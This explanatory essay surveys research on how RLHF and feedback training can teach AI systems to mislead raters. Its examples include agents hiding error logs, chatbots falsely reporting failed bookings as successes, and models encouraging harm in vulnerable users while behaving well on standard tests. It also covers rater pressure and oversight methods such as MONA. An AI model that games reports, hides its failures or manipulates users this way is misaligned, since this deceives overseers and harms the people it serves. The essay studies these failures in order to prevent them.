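AI agents do much of their work out of sight, for example by running commands in the background. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what RLHF rewards when raters see only part of what happened. In its main example, an agent installs software and the rater reads the log. The agent can add an instruction that discards error messages. If the installation then fails, the log shows nothing, as if the agent had never tried.

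In an example with invented values, a successful installation is worth 10, a failure with visible errors −5, a failure with hidden errors −6 and no attempt 0. Installations succeed half the time. A rater who sees a silent log thinks it equally likely that the agent hid a failure or didn't try, and so values what happened at 0.5 × (−6) + 0.5 × 0 = −3.

| What the agent does | True average value | Rater's average estimate |
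|---|---|---|
| Doesn't try | 0 | −3 |
| Tries and shows any errors | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−5) = 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Tries and hides any errors | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−6) = 2 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−3) = 3.5 |

Showing errors is best for the user, but hiding them scores highest. Showing them would score higher only if the rater attributed more than 83% of silent logs to hidden failures.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. A system's behavior qualifies, relative to an alternative behavior, if raters overestimate its results by more on average and also score it higher.

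A more suspicious rater doesn't always help. Suppose that installations succeed only 10% of the time, so the agent shouldn't try, and that the rater blames a hidden failure for 90% of silent logs. Not trying now scores −5.4, while trying and showing the errors scores −3.5, so the agent learns to attempt an installation that isn't worth attempting, to avoid looking as if it hid a failure. This is an example of overjustification, in which a system gets worse results to stop raters underestimating it. Another example is a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard they worked and leaves no time to discuss what to do next. In Lang and colleagues' simulations of the installation task, ordinary RLHF produced both kinds of mistake.

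"When Your AIs Deceive You" proves that deceptive inflation and overjustification are the only two ways to go wrong in its model. If the behaviour that scores best isn't truly the best, and the truly best behaviour doesn't score best, then the top-scoring behaviour must show one or both. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, a log that depends only on what happened, and raters who follow the Bradley–Terry model using their own estimates of value.

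A rater who knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly would give the right scores on average, because they would know what a silent log from this agent meant. Hiding therefore helps the agent only while the rater is wrong about how it behaves. This is likely during training, because the agent's behavior keeps changing.

A developer could try to correct for this by including the rater's beliefs in the reward calculation. This led to the best behaviour in three of four small tests. But the developer has to know what raters believe, and even that isn't always enough. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was ready to discard errors, so no number of ratings can show how much the rater would mind.

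### Convincing people without being right

A system can also mislead raters who have all the evidence in front of them but little time to check it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared small models before and after RLHF on two tasks. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people with experience of such tasks, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run tests on it.

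The researchers trained one version of the question-answering model with a reward model fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments, and another with one fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena. False approvals in the table are the share of wrong outputs that evaluators judged correct.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
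| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. With the first reward, evaluators were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random. Evaluators still made an effort, since they used the full three minutes on questions and spent slightly longer on programs after RLHF than before.

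The trained models had become better at defending wrong answers. They invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted themselves less. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

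Later work casts doubt on how much of this is due to ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models for the question task were never given the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right without being able to check it. The model in training was given only the start of each passage, which in about 87% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

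Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with Chatbot Arena votes. They supplied the full passages, used a newer model and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the tests with human evaluators or retrain the programming model.

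*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the re-examination, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text, and that many developers with limited computing power cut off long inputs. They still claim the deception was unintended.

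The human results still show that training can make wrong answers more convincing to careful people who are short of time. But in that set-up, the reward model couldn't recognize a right answer and the model being trained usually couldn't find one, so persuasion was nearly the only way to score well. When both models had the passage, correct answers scored higher. The danger is therefore greatest where nobody can check the answer, as with much personal advice.

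### Changing the preferences that do the scoring

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) consider systems that can change what people want. Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes one fixed reward function, but they use a separate one for each state of mind the person might be in. The system's actions can move the person from one state to another, and the person may score the same action differently in each.

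In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and would at first score the system −100 for showing him one. Seeing it makes him a believer, and he scores each later one +100. If Bob's preferences at each moment determine that moment's reward, showing him three conspiracy theories earns the system −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, more than it gets for leaving him alone.

Using Bob's original preferences throughout would protect him here. But if he already believes in conspiracies when the developer records his preferences, the system will keep him believing in them and pull him back if he begins to have doubts. Carroll and colleagues also adapt an example from Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. A system that serves his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one while he is miserable.

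Judging an assistant by a person's later preferences, rather than her earlier ones, lets the assistant influence the preferences it is judged by. Suppose Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. The developer has trained the assistant to maximize her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly and truly satisfied, though her earlier self might have been horrified.

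Carroll and colleagues compare eight choices, and each has a cost.

| Whose preferences count | Why a developer might choose them | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | They are the one living through it | Rewards changing them into someone easier to please |
| The person's at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Ignores every earlier objection, so any influence that wins them over pays |
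| The person's at the start | Later changes can't raise the score directly | Can lock in early views or make the person miserable |
| Those they would have developed without the system | Allows natural growth | Gives up on helping them grow further, and can still push them off course |
| Those at each moment, if the system leaves their development unchanged | Rules out influence | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
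| Those at the present step only, ignoring the future | Removes the reward for long-term schemes | Still rewards quick tricks such as clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| One set that the developer considers correct | Clear, and good if the choice is right | Somebody has to make that choice for other people |
| Every version of the person, each of whom must find the system at least as good as none | No version is worse off | Often allows nothing except inaction |

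They compare standard RLHF to using a person's preferences at the end, because raters judge a reply after it has affected them. It also resembles the option that ignores the future, since raters usually judge one reply at a time. Hindsight feedback, as in RLHS, delays the judgement, which helps if the person has learned more in the meantime, but not if the system has changed what they want. Hibbard's later proposal, to judge the future by the values of people alive today, is close to using the preferences at the start.

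We can't tell from the scores alone which choice is right. The piano pupil might also have given early lessons −100 and later ones +100, yet few people would want a teacher to give up for that reason. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable. Their examples are very simple and assume the developer knows everybody's preferences exactly. That assumption strengthens the conclusion, because it means better data wouldn't remove the need for a value judgement. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, since people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

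Their model has no direct way to record how people want to be influenced, which the definition of manufactured assent depends on. Developers can sometimes find out by asking. Alice told the assistant in advance how to treat her later requests, which is good evidence that she wouldn't have endorsed being soothed out of her plan. This evidence isn't conclusive, because people also make resolutions they are right to abandon.

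### Training a chatbot on simulated thumbs

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a chatbot learns when a developer trains it directly on users' ratings. They started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training, and trained it repeatedly until its ratings stopped rising.

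1. The chatbot talks to simulated users, played by a language model.
2. The simulated users rate its replies from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers treat the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-ups and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs.
4. They train the chatbot to make replies like those in the thumbs-up conversations more likely and replies like those in the thumbs-down conversations less likely.

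The conversations began from 128,000 different situations in four environments.

| Environment | Situation | What simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user feels drawn to something harmful, such as gambling, theft or violence | Support for doing it | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking | The user wants a flight, hotel, restaurant or event booking, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Hearing nothing about an error | To report a successful booking, discourage the user from booking, or carry on as if nothing had gone wrong |
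| Advice on an action | The user is unsure about trying something harmful, such as smoking | Later replies, if they had gone ahead and enjoyed it | To leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
| Politics | The user asks about a disputed topic in a way that reveals their opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of selling medicine from work to buy lottery tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and advised on how to avoid notice.

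The false booking reports are a clear case of manufactured assent, because users were pleased about bookings that didn't exist. Agreeing with a user's politics is closer to ordinary flattery, since the user already held the opinion. Williams and colleagues call all of this feedback gaming and reserve "tampering" for deeper, more lasting changes to people, such as changes in their values. The experiments therefore show a system learning to hide facts and mislead, but they don't test whether it would learn to change what people want.

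### Targeting 2% of users

Not every user in a therapy conversation would realistically reward harmful encouragement, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy training with a mixture of users. Most rated sound advice more highly, but a minority, whose profiles described them as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and to treat the rest appropriately. When the researchers changed only the character traits in a user's profile, the chatbot's advice changed.

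The chatbot also learned to treat vulnerable users differently when their profiles didn't mention gullibility. In another version, the vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot used colour preference to tell them apart. In a third, half the users were vulnerable and every conversation began in the same way, so the chatbot had to work out from the conversation which kind of user it was talking to. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others.

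Such behaviour is hard to find by sampling. If a chatbot harms every vulnerable user and nobody else, and 2% of users are vulnerable, a reviewer who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance (0.98^100) of seeing nothing wrong. Standard tests did worse when Williams and colleagues gave their trained chatbots two published tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. Scores often didn't change after training, even for chatbots trained entirely on vulnerable users, and the chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as before. A test can't detect targeted behaviour if its prompts don't contain the cues that trigger it.

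Newer research looks for this behaviour directly. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026), for example, studies how to measure and detect manipulation that targets users' vulnerabilities.

### Safeguards that backfired

Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. They first mixed ordinary safety data into the training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when safety data made up as much as three-quarters of the training data, but it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. A developer who relied on those tests would have thought the problem was shrinking.

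They then had GPT-4o mini, a stronger model, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried four versions of this filter, including one with written principles and one that used the removed conversations as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was best everywhere. In the booking environment, it stopped the chatbot from claiming that a failed booking had succeeded, but the chatbot instead learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The filter often missed this, even though the researchers had told it that the user couldn't see the error and that hiding errors counted as deception.

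The failure in the therapy and politics environments had a different cause. There, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

### Simulated users and small models

These experiments are from 2024, and the models are now old and were small even then. The harmful behaviour also emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, so it wasn't limited to Llama. The researchers acknowledge that parts of the set-up are unrealistic. The booking tool always failed, and simulated users who did something harmful always had a good experience.

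The bigger limitation is that simulated users gave all the ratings. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), a paper on models that compete for audiences, describes growing evidence that training with simulated users is promising. But *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites researchers who call them unreliable substitutes for people in tests of AI agents. The experiments therefore can't show how often a deployed chatbot would learn to manipulate people.

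They support the conditional claim that if some users reward harmful replies and the chatbot can recognize those users, training can teach it to treat them differently. The condition is plausible. In *Who's in Charge?*, real users gave more thumbs-ups than average to conversations that risked disempowering them, and OpenAI believes that thumbs ratings contributed to GPT-4o's flattery. Chandna and colleagues doubt the evidence about paid raters but accept that training on users' feedback has led to such problems in practice. Paid raters are also harder to target, because the chatbot usually knows nothing about them.

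### Controlling what raters compare

A system can also get a bad trait rewarded without misleading anyone. If a model's best replies during RLHF all share an unwanted trait, raters will choose them for their quality. Because comparisons don't record the reason for a choice, the reward model may learn to favour the trait too. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee demonstrate this effect in *Alignment Tampering* (2026).

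Researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, so that when a prompt contained "can you", its good replies kept mentioning "AI" and its bad replies didn't. GPT-4.1 ranked four replies to each prompt, and the researchers used the best and worst as a training pair. Only the better reply kept mentioning "AI" in 41.2% of the pairs, and only the worse one did in 0.1%.

Hahm and colleagues recruited 20 participants online to check that people would choose in the same way. Each participant read 50 prompts with four replies apiece and picked the best and worst replies, considering qualities such as accuracy, relevance and harmlessness. In 36.05% of cases, only the reply picked as best had the trait, and in 1.31% only the worst did. When just one of the two had the trait, it was therefore the one picked as best about 96% of the time.

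The reward model wrongly learned to favor replies that mentioned "AI". It scored them higher in 77% of new pairs with similar content, whereas GPT-4.1, which had provided the rankings, preferred the reply without the mention in 79% of similar pairs. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of replies that mentioned "AI" from 19% to 100%. In further tests, picking the highest-scoring of several replies was enough to increase sexism, promotion of brands such as Nike, and talk of self-preservation.

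Replacing the reward model didn't solve the problem. Four independent reward models with no bias toward the word "AI" still picked the replies that contained it, because those replies were better. Collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model eventually slowed the spread of the trait, but quality also improved more slowly. The trait didn't spread when the researchers made replies with and without it equally good, so its spread depended on its link to quality.

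The raters' assent here was genuine. They wanted the best reply, picked it, and would probably pick it again if they knew about the experiment. But they would object to what the reward model learned from their choices. Hahm and colleagues themselves built the link between quality and the trait, and they say it is an open question whether such a link would arise in ordinary training.

### Manufactured wellbeing

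An assistant rewarded for people's wellbeing instead of their approval has no incentive to seek approving clicks, but it still has an incentive to influence people. Alice's assistant, for example, raised her satisfaction by making her worry less about her health.

A system could also raise people's satisfaction by lowering their expectations. Suppose a job-seeker's satisfaction is the quality of the job they find minus the quality they expected. Someone who expects an 8 and finds a 6 has a satisfaction of −2. If a chatbot persuades them that the market is terrible, they may expect only a 4, apply for fewer good jobs and end up with a 5. Their satisfaction is now +1, although the job is worse. Ratings given after the job search can therefore reward a system for lowering expectations, whereas the RLHS experiments found that immediate ratings can reward it for raising them.

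Mood reports depend heavily on timing. The trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests that a system rewarded for people's mood straight after a conversation would learn to be warm. If the system could predict when the survey was coming, it could be warm only just before it.

Waiting for the consequences before asking for ratings doesn't necessarily help either. In Williams and colleagues' advice environment, users gave some ratings after they had acted, and the chatbot learned to steer them towards the action that would raise those ratings. The simulated harm felt good at first, so a much longer wait might have changed the ratings. But a system can also mislead people about the outcome itself. Lang and colleagues imagine a system that manages somebody's savings and falsely assures the owner that they are growing, so the owner would sincerely report feeling secure.

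Developers can make such influence harder by having a separate service ask the follow-up questions, hiding the timing from the chatbot, and checking answers against records it can't alter, such as bank statements or blood tests. A bank statement would expose the false report about savings, but not that a chatbot had talked someone into expecting less from life. Those lower expectations would last until the follow-up, no matter who asked the questions.

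Whether Alice's satisfaction is a failure depends partly on which theory of wellbeing we use. She is worse off under an objective-list theory that includes health. A hedonist would want to know how she feels if she becomes ill. Under a simple desire theory, she has what she now wants, but an informed-desire theorist would ask whether she would still want it if she knew what the food was doing to her and why the assistant had stopped mentioning it.

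A model's account of its motives is poor evidence on this point. Williams and colleagues asked one of their trained chatbots to reason in writing before replying to users in the therapy environment. The chatbot almost always justified its harmful replies by appealing to the user's wellbeing, even if that required misreading the user's situation.

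## Assent given under pressure

People may also say yes to a system that has neither misled them nor changed their minds. *Coerced assent* is agreement people give because disagreeing would have bad consequences for them. They know what they think and would say no if it were safe.

Suppose a manager asks four employees whether the company's new AI assistant helps them, and all four say yes.

| Private view | Why the employee says yes | What could reveal the reason |
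|---|---|---|
| None in particular | Agreeing is easier (acquiescence) | Asking the reverse question |
| It helps | The assistant hid its mistakes (manufactured assent) | Showing the employee the mistakes |
| It doesn't help | The manager chose it and decides on promotions (coerced assent) | Letting the employee answer without anyone knowing |
| It helps | The employee has given up hope of getting a human assistant (an adapted preference) | Offering a human assistant |

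An employee who expects to be punished for criticizing a manager will keep quiet, even if nobody has made a threat and the manager would welcome the criticism.

### How concealment inflates approval

The economist Timur Kuran calls this behaviour preference falsification. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes him defining a private preference as what someone would express without social pressure, and a public preference as what they actually convey to others. A person falsifies by choosing a public preference that differs from the private one. People also value saying what they really think, according to a paper by Kuran quoted in *Quick Take*, so they lose something by concealing it.

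Suppose 40 of 100 employees like the assistant and 60 don't. Those 60 place values on speaking honestly that are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and they all expect a penalty of 3 for criticizing the assistant. The 18 who value honesty at less than 3 will say they like the assistant, so reported approval is 58% even though most employees dislike it. If the expected penalty rises to 6, another 18 will say the same and reported approval will reach 76%, although the assistant hasn't improved.

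A system rewarded for approval therefore gains from anything that deters people from criticizing it. A companion chatbot that acts hurt when a user complains is one possible example. Wellbeing questions have the same weakness if people fear the consequences of answering honestly, as when employees think their employer will read what they say about stress.

### Estimating what people hide

Researchers can use a list experiment to estimate how many people hide an opinion. They ask people how many items on a list they support, but not which ones. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023), in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, describe a series of such experiments in Russia, each with about 1,600 people. In January 2015, they randomly divided respondents into two groups. One group saw the names of three politicians, and the other saw the same three plus Vladimir Putin.

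The first group, shown three politicians, supported 1.11 on average. The second group, shown the same three plus Putin, supported 1.92. Because the groups were random, they should support the other three politicians equally, so the difference of 0.81 means about 81% of people supported Putin. When asked directly, 86% said they did. This five-point gap was not statistically significant, so the experiment gave little sign that people were hiding opposition.

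By 2021 the gap had grown to about 20 points, but this doesn't necessarily mean that many Russians had begun to lie about supporting Putin. Frye and colleagues had also run placebo experiments on politicians whom Russians have no obvious reason to fear criticizing, such as Fidel Castro, and the list produced lower support than the direct question in these too.

| Politician and date | Direct question | List estimate | List estimate as a share of direct |
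|---|---|---|---|
| Putin, January 2015 | 86% | 79–81% | 92–94% |
| Castro, 2015 | 60% | 51% | 85% |
| Putin, March 2021 | 63% | 40–44% | 63–70% |
| Castro, March 2021 | 56% | 34% | 61% |
| Putin, June 2021 | 69% | 46–48% | 67–70% |
| Leonid Brezhnev, June 2021 | 61% | 39% | 64% |
| Pavel Grudinin, June 2021 | 30% | 18% | 60% |
| Putin, June 2022 | 84% | 55–63% | 65–75% |
| Castro, June 2022 | 54% | 23–40% | 43–74% |

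This effect is called artificial deflation. People tend to undercount the items on a list, and they undercount more when the list is longer. If deflation removes a fixed share of support, the last column is no evidence that people were hiding opposition to Putin, because the lists reduced his support by no larger a share than the others'. If it removes a fixed number of points instead, and accounts for all of Grudinin's 12-point gap, about 10 points of Putin's gap in June 2021 remain unexplained. Frye and colleagues think Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested, but they can't rule out some concealment.

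List experiments are also imprecise. In June 2022, the 95% interval for Putin's support ran from 82% to 86% for the direct question but from 54% to 72% for a list of historical leaders, so matching the direct question's precision would have taken about 20 times as many people. The list also doesn't protect people who support none of the politicians on it, because answering zero reveals that they oppose the leader. And the method gives only a group total, so it can't identify who is hiding an opinion.

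Results from China vary more widely. Some list experiments there have found almost no concealment, while others suggest that direct questions overstate support for the government by more than 25 points. Deflation could account for part of that gap. List experiments could also miss some concealment, because people who think the authorities are watching their answers may not trust a list either.

Inflated approval can become sincere. *Endogenous Popularity* reports experiments in four Russian surveys in which information about Putin's popularity changed people's support for him, and list experiments indicated that the change was sincere. If the same is true of AI products, a high rating produced partly by pressure could persuade later users that the product is good.

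### Contentment with few options

A list experiment can't help if people aren't hiding anything. Someone with few options may come to want only what they can get, and then sincerely report that they are content. The philosopher Jon Elster's example is the fox in the fable who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Elster thinks this happens unconsciously, because wanting something unattainable is painful. He argues that the fox's indifference can't justify keeping the grapes from him, since he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them. Elster is objecting to the view that only the satisfaction of wants matters, which implies that keeping the grapes from the fox does no harm.

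Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* separates Elster's objection from one made by Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum. Elster objects that the fox didn't form the preference autonomously, which we can judge only if we know how the preference arose. Sen and Nussbaum judge people's lives by what they are able to do and be, such as being healthy or educated, and this standard doesn't depend on what the person wants. They object that people who have gone without these things for years may be satisfied with very little, so their satisfaction is a poor guide to how well they are doing.

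Adapted preferences are a hard case for both kinds of reward. Suppose a man who can't afford a therapist relies on a chatbot. His thumbs-ups and reports of a good mood are both sincere, so a developer who trains on either will conclude that the chatbot is serving him well. The developer might conclude otherwise using an objective list of what makes a life good, but the man might reject that list as somebody else's idea of a good life.

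*In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many preferences philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational, and that the test is the person's own appraisal of them. For example, a runner who takes up chess after an injury may love it and be glad to have changed. Treating such a preference as a defect would mean discounting the views of anyone whose options have narrowed, including many disabled and poor people.

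But how a person judges a preference may have adapted along with the preference. Offering a real alternative gives better evidence. If 100 contented chatbot users were offered free therapy and 60 took it up and preferred it to the chatbot, their earlier contentment would have been poor evidence that the chatbot was what they wanted most. If only five took it up, the developer would learn less, since some of the others might have stopped believing that anything better could work for them.

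### When a rating counts as consent

In medical ethics, a patient's agreement counts as valid consent only if the patient understands what they are agreeing to, has the capacity to decide, is free from undue pressure, and can really refuse. A thumbs-up can be useful evidence that somebody liked a reply without meeting these conditions. But the conditions matter if a developer treats ratings as permission, for example by defending a chatbot's behaviour on the grounds that users chose it.

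Users who press a thumbs button often can't tell whether the company will train on the rating or who will read the conversation. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI pays contractors to read real chats, and that Europe's top court ruled in 2025 that the company collecting the data must inform users. Paid raters may know little more. *A Survey of NLP-Related Crowdsourcing HITs* (2021) found that consent forms were often missing from language tasks on a crowdsourcing platform. Even a well-informed rater can't know what a reward model will generalize from their choice. For example, a user who rewards reassurance about a job interview hasn't agreed that the chatbot should reassure somebody about chest pains.

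A rating doesn't show whether the person who gave it was able to judge the reply. Most adults can judge whether they like a recipe or an email draft, but some of the users in *Who's in Charge?* were experiencing delusions that the assistant had confirmed.

Users feel fairly little pressure when they press a thumbs button, because they normally do it in private. Verbal assent is more exposed to pressure, because the user is speaking to the system they are judging. When a companion chatbot asks whether it has helped, for example, a user may answer "yes" to avoid spoiling the conversation.

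Users can easily ignore a chatbot's rating button, and nearly all of them do. Refusing to use the chatbot is harder for an employee whose company requires it, or for someone who has nobody else to talk to. A high rating from such a person doesn't show that they accept the arrangement, because they aren't really free to leave.

An ordinary recipe rating may therefore meet every condition except full information, while a lonely user's rating of a companion chatbot during a crisis may meet none of the four.

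### Pressure on paid raters

Paid raters have a more obvious reason to conform. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by a union and a campaign group, surveyed 160 US data workers, whose median pay was $15 an hour. It found that 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities and 25% relied on public assistance. On crowdsourcing platforms, a client can also reject finished work and not pay for it. In the 2021 survey of language tasks, workers had recorded rejections by 10 of 72 clients, and four of those had rejected more than a quarter of the work. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports that workers may avoid longer studies for fear that a rejection would damage their record.

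This shows that disagreement could be expensive, not that raters change their answers. The most direct evidence that they do comes from *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation. It concludes that the threat of non-payment leads workers, especially in poorer countries, to suppress their own views and guess what the client wants. But the review covers many kinds of labelling, such as identifying hate speech. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) acknowledges that there is little direct evidence about people who compare chatbot replies.

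Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) reports that OpenAI tended to reject applicants for the project by Ouyang and colleagues if they agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. In its 2022 work, Anthropic instead let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and banned only a few for very poor work.

Screening can select people who already agree, so it isn't coercion in itself. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants share the researchers' view on a disputed question. If the researchers reject 20 of the 40 dissenters, 75% of those who remain will agree with them. If they keep all 100 applicants and 15 dissenters pretend to agree, 75% will express agreement. The developer can't tell from the ratings which has happened.

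Raters who know about a threshold can also choose where to conform. A rater who honestly agrees with the researchers on 70 of 100 comparisons has to change only five answers to reach 75. They will presumably change answers where they can guess that the researchers disagree with them, which are also those where an independent opinion would have told the researchers the most.

Whether such conformity is a fault depends on what the raters are for. According to Coyne, they may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, provide independent evidence, or have authority as representatives of the public. A rater who guesses what the designers want does the first job well but defeats the purpose of the other two. Coyne worries that a company may present ratings as the judgement of experts or the public while selecting and correcting raters to match its own views, which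 would make the company seem less responsible for the result than it is.

Some checks on raters put less pressure on honest dissenters. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) studies bonuses for raters who do well on questions with preset answers, hidden among the ordinary ones. It recommends choosing questions whose answers are highly certain, which catches carelessness without punishing disagreement on disputed questions. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) notes that raters may legitimately hold different preferences, and proposes checking whether each rater is self-consistent instead of comparing raters with experts. This removes the reward for agreeing with an expert, but a rater who always guesses what the company wants will still pass easily.

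Raters may not feel this as pressure. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), based on fieldwork at two image-labelling companies, found that most annotators didn't see the categories handed down to them as an imposition. They thought the client knew best how to label data for its own product. This may be a reasonable view of a job that consists of extending someone else's judgement, or the annotators may have adapted their preferences to having little say.

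### Why more ratings don't cancel the bias

If pressure pushes raters in the same direction, collecting more ratings won't correct the bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate the effect under a related hypothesis, that strain from distressing work makes raters favour warm, validating replies. Let *f* be the share of ratings made under strain and δ the amount by which strain changes the probability of choosing such a reply. The overall probability then changes by *f*δ, regardless of the number of ratings. If *f* is 0.2 and δ is 0.15, the split between two equally good replies shifts from 50–50 to 53–47 in favour of the warmer one.

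The reward gap is only 0.12, but with a light penalty on drift (β = 0.1), a system that started out equally likely to give either reply would end up giving the favoured one 77% of the time. The same arithmetic applies if the cause is fear of losing work.

Shared working conditions also make raters' answers correlated, so a large workforce provides less information than its size suggests. In a hypothetical workforce of 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between answers within a group, the ratings would be only as informative as those of about 48 independent people. Nobody has measured the actual correlation among RLHF raters. Testing the most direct prediction, that raters favour validation more as their exposure to distressing material grows, would require records that only the companies and their contractors hold.

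### Users who depend on the system

There is even less evidence about dependent users. None of the trials of chatbot users described earlier tested whether people who rely on a system hold back criticism of it. Kirk and colleagues found that people who used warmer chatbots were sadder when conversations ended, which suggests that some users would mind losing the chatbot. But the participants had no reason to think that they would lose access to it if they gave it a bad rating.

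A large company could test this with a list experiment. One random group of users would count how many of three harmless statements were true of them, such as "I usually use the app in the evening". Another group would do the same with those three statements plus "I have said a reply helped when it didn't". Imprecision would be less of a problem than in the Russian surveys, because a margin of error of 10 points with 1,600 people shrinks to about 1 point with 160,000. The company would still need a placebo statement to check for deflation, and users would have to believe that nobody could trace an answer to them.

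## Approval without a reason to influence the judge

A system rewarded for the approval it receives over weeks or months can gain by changing the person who gives it. A developer can remove that gain and still use approval by rewarding each action only for how people rate that action, not for how it affects their later ratings.

### Choosing what the judge would rate highest

Paul Christiano proposed such a system in *Approval directed agents* (2014). An agent called Arthur estimates how highly an overseer called Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arthur doesn't look for actions that would make Hugh rate later actions more generously.

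For example, a user might show a chatbot a business plan with a serious flaw and rate the reply out of 10, then come back a week later for more advice and rate that too.

| First reply | Rating now | Rating a week later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the flaw | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| Tells the user to stop listening to sceptical friends | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Praises the plan | 8 | 5 | 13 |

A system that maximizes total approval would turn the user against their friends so that nobody contradicts its later advice. A system that maximizes only the first rating of each reply gains nothing by doing this. But it would praise a user's flawed plan, whereas the first system would not, because the user would be disappointed a week later. Christiano's proposal therefore depends on the rating that Hugh, the overseer, would give an action after considering it at length. If Hugh would give the praise only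 a 2 after a few hours with the plan, Arthur, the agent, points out the flaw instead.

Hugh's ratings also have to reflect how much is at stake. Christiano describes a bridge that Arthur thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, while Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh would give −1,000 for driving onto a bridge that collapses, the expected rating is 0.99 − 10, or about −9, so Arthur doesn't cross. The comparisons used in RLHF would not capture this difference.

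Christiano argues that mistakes in such a system would do limited damage. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur behaves half-heartedly but doesn't work against him. The drawback is that Arthur acts only on what looks good to both of them. In chess, it would play the moves Hugh thinks are good, even if it could find better ones.

### Training one step at a time

Christiano described how a system should choose, but a developer also has to train it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, propose a method whose full name is myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward and the rewards that follow:

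r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where γ again sets how much later rewards count. MONA sets γ to 0, so an action earns only its own reward. That reward includes an approval score for how useful the overseer expects the action to be later on. The overseer's foresight thus replaces the system's own long-range planning.

MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which a system gets a high reward through an undesired strategy that takes at least two steps to work. For example, turning the user against their friends raises the reward only if there is a second rating. Farquhar and colleagues prove that under MONA a system has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to control the current approval score, for instance by making a rater believe an action will turn out well.

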